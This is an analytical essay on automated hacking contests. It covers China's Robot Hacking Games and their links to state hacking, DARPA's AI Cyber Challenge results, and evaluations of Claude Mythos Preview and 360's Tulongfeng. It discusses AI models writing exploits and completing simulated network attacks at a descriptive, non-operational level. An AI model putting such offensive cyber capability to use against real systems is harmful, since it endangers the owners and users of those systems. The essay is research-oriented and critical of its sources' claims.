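Cary argues that national leaders signaled they wanted automated hacking tools, and that repeated contests kept universities, companies and military laboratories working on them. By running the contests, the military could see who had the best people and machines. Cary concludes that state hackers would then probably adopt what they saw.

The claim that the contests were held repeatedly has the strongest evidence. Universities and companies announced their wins, and several of the announcements name the organizers. In 2019, a magazine on military and civilian cooperation promoted the RHG format as a new standard for Chinese contests. The later study of the Wangding Cup shows that the format was still in use after the period Cary covered.

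The political mandate is harder to establish. Cary reasons that political pressure must draw teams in, because prizes of $50,000 would not pay for even one American researcher. Party committees in universities and companies can encourage participation, and an organization that could help but declined would be out of step with the party. But Cary names no organization that entered because of such pressure, and many teams might have entered without it, for more ordinary reasons. Cary and Benincasa cite a 2023 white paper, prepared under the Ministry of Education's guidance, in which 75% of colleges offered financial rewards to students who did well in hacking contests.

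The claim that the contests made talent visible to the military is easier to accept, since an organizer learns who wins. Whether the military actively recruited from them is less certain. Cary described the Qiangwang Cup as a contest for college students and suggested that the PLA university might be using it to recruit. In 2024 Cary and Benincasa reported that its finalists also included companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They found no formal recruitment program there, although they thought the military was unlikely to pass up the opportunity. They had better evidence for the Wangding Cup. Private documents and a police notice led them to conclude that the police ministry uses that contest to find candidates for a talent program. Cary cites no rule that required teams to hand over their code, so access to the competitors did not necessarily give the military access to their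 machines.

For the last step, Cary relied on an analogy. MIT Technology Review had reported in 2021 that the Chinese government watched hacking contests for new techniques and quickly used them for surveillance in Xinjiang, and Cary judged that the robot contests were "likely no different". But the Xinjiang case involved a working iPhone exploit that could be used as soon as it was demonstrated, whereas robot contests produce exploits that work only on practice programs. To use the technology, the state would have to take over a competing machine or hire its builders, then adapt the machine to commercial software. Cary did not claim that anyone had finished that work, and expected parts such as fuzzers to improve piecemeal.

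Cary and Benincasa later found a contest that may itself have been an operation. Before the Zhujian Cup of December 2023, students filled out a background check and promised to delete any data they acquired and any backdoors they left on the target, which would be unnecessary on an ordinary practice network. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the target was real but acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. The case makes it more believable that the state uses hacking contests in general, but it involved student hackers, and no public source shows that a machine from the Robot Hacking Games has been used in an operation.

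### The company that hosted the contests

The closest documented link between the contests and real hacking is through Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity firm. Cary wrote in an endnote that the firm had hosted all of China's robot hacking contests and owned the format as intellectual property. It also operates the practice networks for at least 26 of the recurring contests that Cary and Benincasa identified.

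In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized control of a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) run by Integrity Technology Group. US agencies said the botnet had affected more than 260,000 devices by June of that year and linked it to Flax Typhoon, a hacking group they consider state-sponsored. The US government sanctioned the company in January 2025. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*, Flax Typhoon used infrastructure tied to the company against multiple victims between summer 2022 and fall 2023.

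China and the company reject the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of using the issue to "defame and smear China", and the company said the sanctions have "no factual basis", according to ABC News' *Beijing-based cyber group protests US sanctions for its alleged role in hacks*.

Cary and Benincasa think that running practice networks probably made the company better at real operations, because its staff could study how contestants attacked and defended. They say the extent is unclear and give no example. The American charges concern the botnet and the intrusions, not contest tools. According to the U.S. Treasury, Flax Typhoon broke into victims' computers through publicly known vulnerabilities and kept control with legitimate remote-access software. Neither step requires a machine that can discover new vulnerabilities.

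## Did the contests foresee how AI would automate hacking?

Observers who judged by the contests were right that machines would learn to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software, but they expected the progress to come from machines built for that purpose. In April 2026, a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws came instead from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model made by the American company Anthropic.

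Cary treated the Chinese contests as a warning that the United States might have to invest more to keep any lead it had. He suggested public contests with prizes large enough for winners to build businesses, because the Cyber Grand Challenge had helped launch a few companies.

The security writer Bruce Schneier learned of the Chinese contests from Cary's report and discussed them in a 2022 essay, also called *Robot Hacking Games*. After Mayhem played against human teams in 2016, Schneier had guessed that machines would routinely beat people at hacking in about a decade, as they already did at chess and Go. By 2022 he had no idea whether progress matched that guess, because DARPA had not repeated its contest. He thought contests that combined all the parts of hacking and tested them against rivals were especially valuable, and only China was still holding them. He inferred that most Chinese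 entrants were "certainly" using modern machine learning by then, and that the contests presumably sped up progress.

The essay offers no evidence about what the entrants used. Cary had written that none of them used machine learning, which fits 0xaww's description of a 2021 machine. Some teams may have used it without saying so, but that would not justify the word "certainly". Schneier's point about repetition is more plausible but hard to check, because too little is public about the Chinese scoring for outsiders to compare one year's machines with the next.

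### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran roughly the kind of contest Cary had asked for, the AI Cyber Challenge. Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

The machines again worked without human help, but on very different software. According to *SoK*, the targets were real open-source projects, such as the data-transfer tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The machines received the source code, could consult large language models, and did not attack one another.

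The final lasted about 143 hours and covered 53 challenge projects, five of which went unscored. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The organizers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand to resemble old ones, so that a model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

A proof of vulnerability now only had to trigger a fault, such as a crash. It earned one to two points, depending on speed, while a working patch earned three to six. Machines could also score by judging whether another tool's bug report was genuine and correctly linking a proof to its patch. An idle machine would have scored zero under these rules because every point required a submission, whereas in 2016 it would have finished around third.

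| Team | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

(The final score also includes points for bug reports and linked findings, less penalties for wrong submissions.)

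In the final, the machines together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Better machines explain only part of that rise. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself, a rule the organizers dropped for the final. To test patching, they also filled some of the final's projects with flaws that a fuzzer could find. However, three unscored practice rounds before the final let teams and organizers fix problems that would otherwise have caused failures, which supports Schneier's belief in repetition.

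The machines also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's announcement counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while the later analysis in *SoK* counts 25 flaws and 12 patches. Every team found at least one such flaw. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, lists 11 patches for software written in Java and none for the six unplanted flaws in C, the language in which memory mistakes like the overlong name are common. Computing and model use cost $359,000 across the whole final, or about $152 for each successful task.

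### What decided the 2025 ranking

Team Atlanta won largely because its system kept running. The final had seven phases, but Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug's system had the second-best score for proofs, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches severely reduced its total score. Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0 before penalties, then lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions.

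*SoK* tested basic techniques on the same flaws in a laboratory to see how hard the tasks were. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent with no special training in security, used a model from February 2025 and produced valid patches for 33. *SoK* concludes that a machine that applied such techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

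No such machine competed, and the laboratory conditions were easier than the contest's. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on the parts of each project that contained flaws, and they gave Claude Code a ready-made proof of each flaw. The real systems broke down on tasks that included finding the right place to look and passing results from one tool to the next. Many of the researchers also work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system. Still, the records of when each machine stopped are good evidence that reliability decided much of the ranking.

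The competing machines found 22 planted flaws that the laboratory fuzzer missed, and the study attributes most of this gain to language models. Many of these flaws lay behind narrow checks like those that defeated fuzzers in 2016. For example, an input might have to be a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form, or still be dangerous after the program decoded it. In 2025 only Team Atlanta combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, the method used against such checks in 2016, while five of the seven teams had a language model read the code and write the crashing input directly. The models had help with 15 of the 22 flaws, because the machines had information on which lines of code had just changed. The models failed on some flaws in curl that required an encrypted input, because they kept getting the calculation wrong.

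Patching was still unreliable. Of 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 20. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed the program's behavior in ways the tests did not cover. Among the finalists, the share of correct patches ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish, which filtered its patches strictly. Cary had remarked in 2021 that nobody trusted machines to patch software unsupervised, and that would still have been reasonable to say after this final.

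DARPA dropped exploitation from the contest by accepting a crash as proof of a vulnerability. Exploitation had been a weak point for the machines in 2016, and the 2025 scores don't show whether machines had improved at it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's contest results from 2025 gave little sign of what followed. In April, its Claude model solved none of the problems in the qualifying round for the DEF CON contest, according to Anthropic. In June, it entered a contest for teams from technology companies and solved 13 of 30 problems in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Mayhem's performance had declined in the same way at DEF CON in 2016.

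Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave the model only to selected organizations, to find and fix flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on capture-the-flag problems and simulated company networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73% of expert-level problems, a category in which no model had solved anything before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

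*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and separates exploiting a known flaw from discovering a new one. The evidence for a jump in exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Several of the tests use known flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, although one test switches off the standard protections. These are much more serious targets than the small network services used in 2016.

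The gain in discovery is harder to measure. Twenty-one organizations with access to Mythos Preview published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 142% above their 2025 baseline that April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which AI tools had already searched several times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

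The curl result also shows why planted flaws are an imperfect measure. DARPA's organizers had planted six in curl for the 2025 final. Reviewers have had no chance to catch a planted flaw, whereas they have missed the flaws left in the real curl despite years of checking.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. It can often build an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, the same purpose that proofs of vulnerability served in 2016. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview. It completed 36.7% of a set of simulated attacks that a model had to carry out from start to finish, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

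Schneier's decade ended in 2026, and his guess was not far off. Machines were beating most human teams in these contests, though not yet the best ones every time. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, 2026) reports a live contest in which autonomous agents finished second overall, ahead of most human teams. In another 2026 contest, run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. The best human team still solved more challenges than the best AI team, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

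Schneier was less accurate about where the evidence would come from. He expected the People's Liberation Army to be the first to learn how well machines could hack, because it was running the contests. The army may have learned this in private, but the public evidence came from an American company and the people who tested its model.

### 360 and the Tianfu Cup

China's best-known claims in 2026 came from 360 Security Technology (also known as Qihoo 360), one of the country's largest cybersecurity firms. The company had been interested in automation for years. Cary quotes its chief executive calling automated vulnerability discovery an "Assassin's Mace" for China, a weapon that gives a weaker side an edge over a stronger one.

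Early in 2026 the company said that its AI agents had helped find nearly 1,000 unknown vulnerabilities, more than 50 of them severe, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. It also took first place at the revived Tianfu Cup, where, unlike in the Robot Hacking Games, people attack real products with whatever tools they like. The company says its AI system helped find about half of the flaws it identified there, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. The win is good evidence that the firm's researchers can break real products with their tools, but it does not show what the AI system could have done without the researchers.

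Eugenio Benincasa, who had studied China's hacking contests with Cary, analyzed the company's announcements and found reasons to doubt them. The company said that an agent had needed only minutes to find a critical Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. It also claimed credit for finding a flaw in the core of Windows that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Benincasa judged that the system was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work without running all of them on its own, and did not yet match what Anthropic had described. Even if some of the claims were inflated, he told Insurance Journal, they pointed to a maturing capability. He also thought that, because of China's reporting rules, better discovery of flaws could lead to offensive use more directly there than in other countries.

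On June 24, 2026, the company's founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a new system, Tulongfeng, as "China's version of Mythos". The company said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 (3%). Reuters could not verify either figure, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The unconfirmed vulnerabilities may still be real, since confirmation takes time, but without a false-alarm rate or a budget, the count cannot support a comparison with Mythos.

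Zhou conceded that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability. He said the company made up for this by combining many agents with its own security expertise, vulnerability databases and automated tools. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the agents build a test environment, then write and run an exploit to confirm each reported flaw. In the same article, Zhou said Microsoft had acknowledged three old flaws the system found, one each in Windows, Office and Excel. The article does not identify them, so the Windows flaw may be the one that Microsoft credits to others.

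Tulongfeng's design is more like a contest machine, with many specialized parts built around a search for flaws, than a single strong model. It also depends on the quality of the models inside it. Chinese teams could have practiced combining such parts in the Robot Hacking Games, but the accounts of Tulongfeng do not link it to any machine that competed there.

### What a contest can measure

Contests are best at exposing failures of integration. In both DARPA finals, machines that could find flaws lost points because of scheduling, crashes or a stray line of code, problems that testing one skill at a time would have missed. But a machine that runs well in a contest may be useless elsewhere without more engineering. More than half a year after the 2025 final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems, though free to download, were largely unusable outside the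 teams that built them. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud setup that no longer existed. After they adapted it to run without that setup, it found ten unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight real projects.

Contest results can also identify skilled people years before their main work. The 360 company's Vulcan team won at Pwn2Own, a contest in which people break into real products, from 2015 to 2017. By 2020 it was by far the largest Chinese contributor to Microsoft's bug-reporting program, and one member, Yuki Chen, accounted for nearly 70% of its reports, according to War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets*. Shellphish and Trail of Bits entered DARPA's first contest and reached the final of its second nearly ten years later.

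A contest's host and rules give some evidence of what a government wants. Military bodies took over some of the Chinese contests, and the format 0xaww described in 2021 rewarded only attack. DARPA moved toward defense. Contestants in its earlier contest exploited one another, while its later contest awarded three times as much for a patch as for a proof of vulnerability, which shows what DARPA wanted to encourage in public. The rules don't show what either country's intelligence services build in secret.

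Contests were a poor guide to the pace of change because each measures progress only once, and the next may come years later under different rules. Nine years passed between DARPA's two finals, and the second took place eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Tests that researchers can rerun on every new model track general-purpose systems much more closely, and the jump in exploitation showed up in their results. These tests also go out of date. Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on several older ones that its results were hard to tell apart from GPT-5.5's, and AISI is now planning simulated networks with active defenders because undefended ones will soon be too easy.
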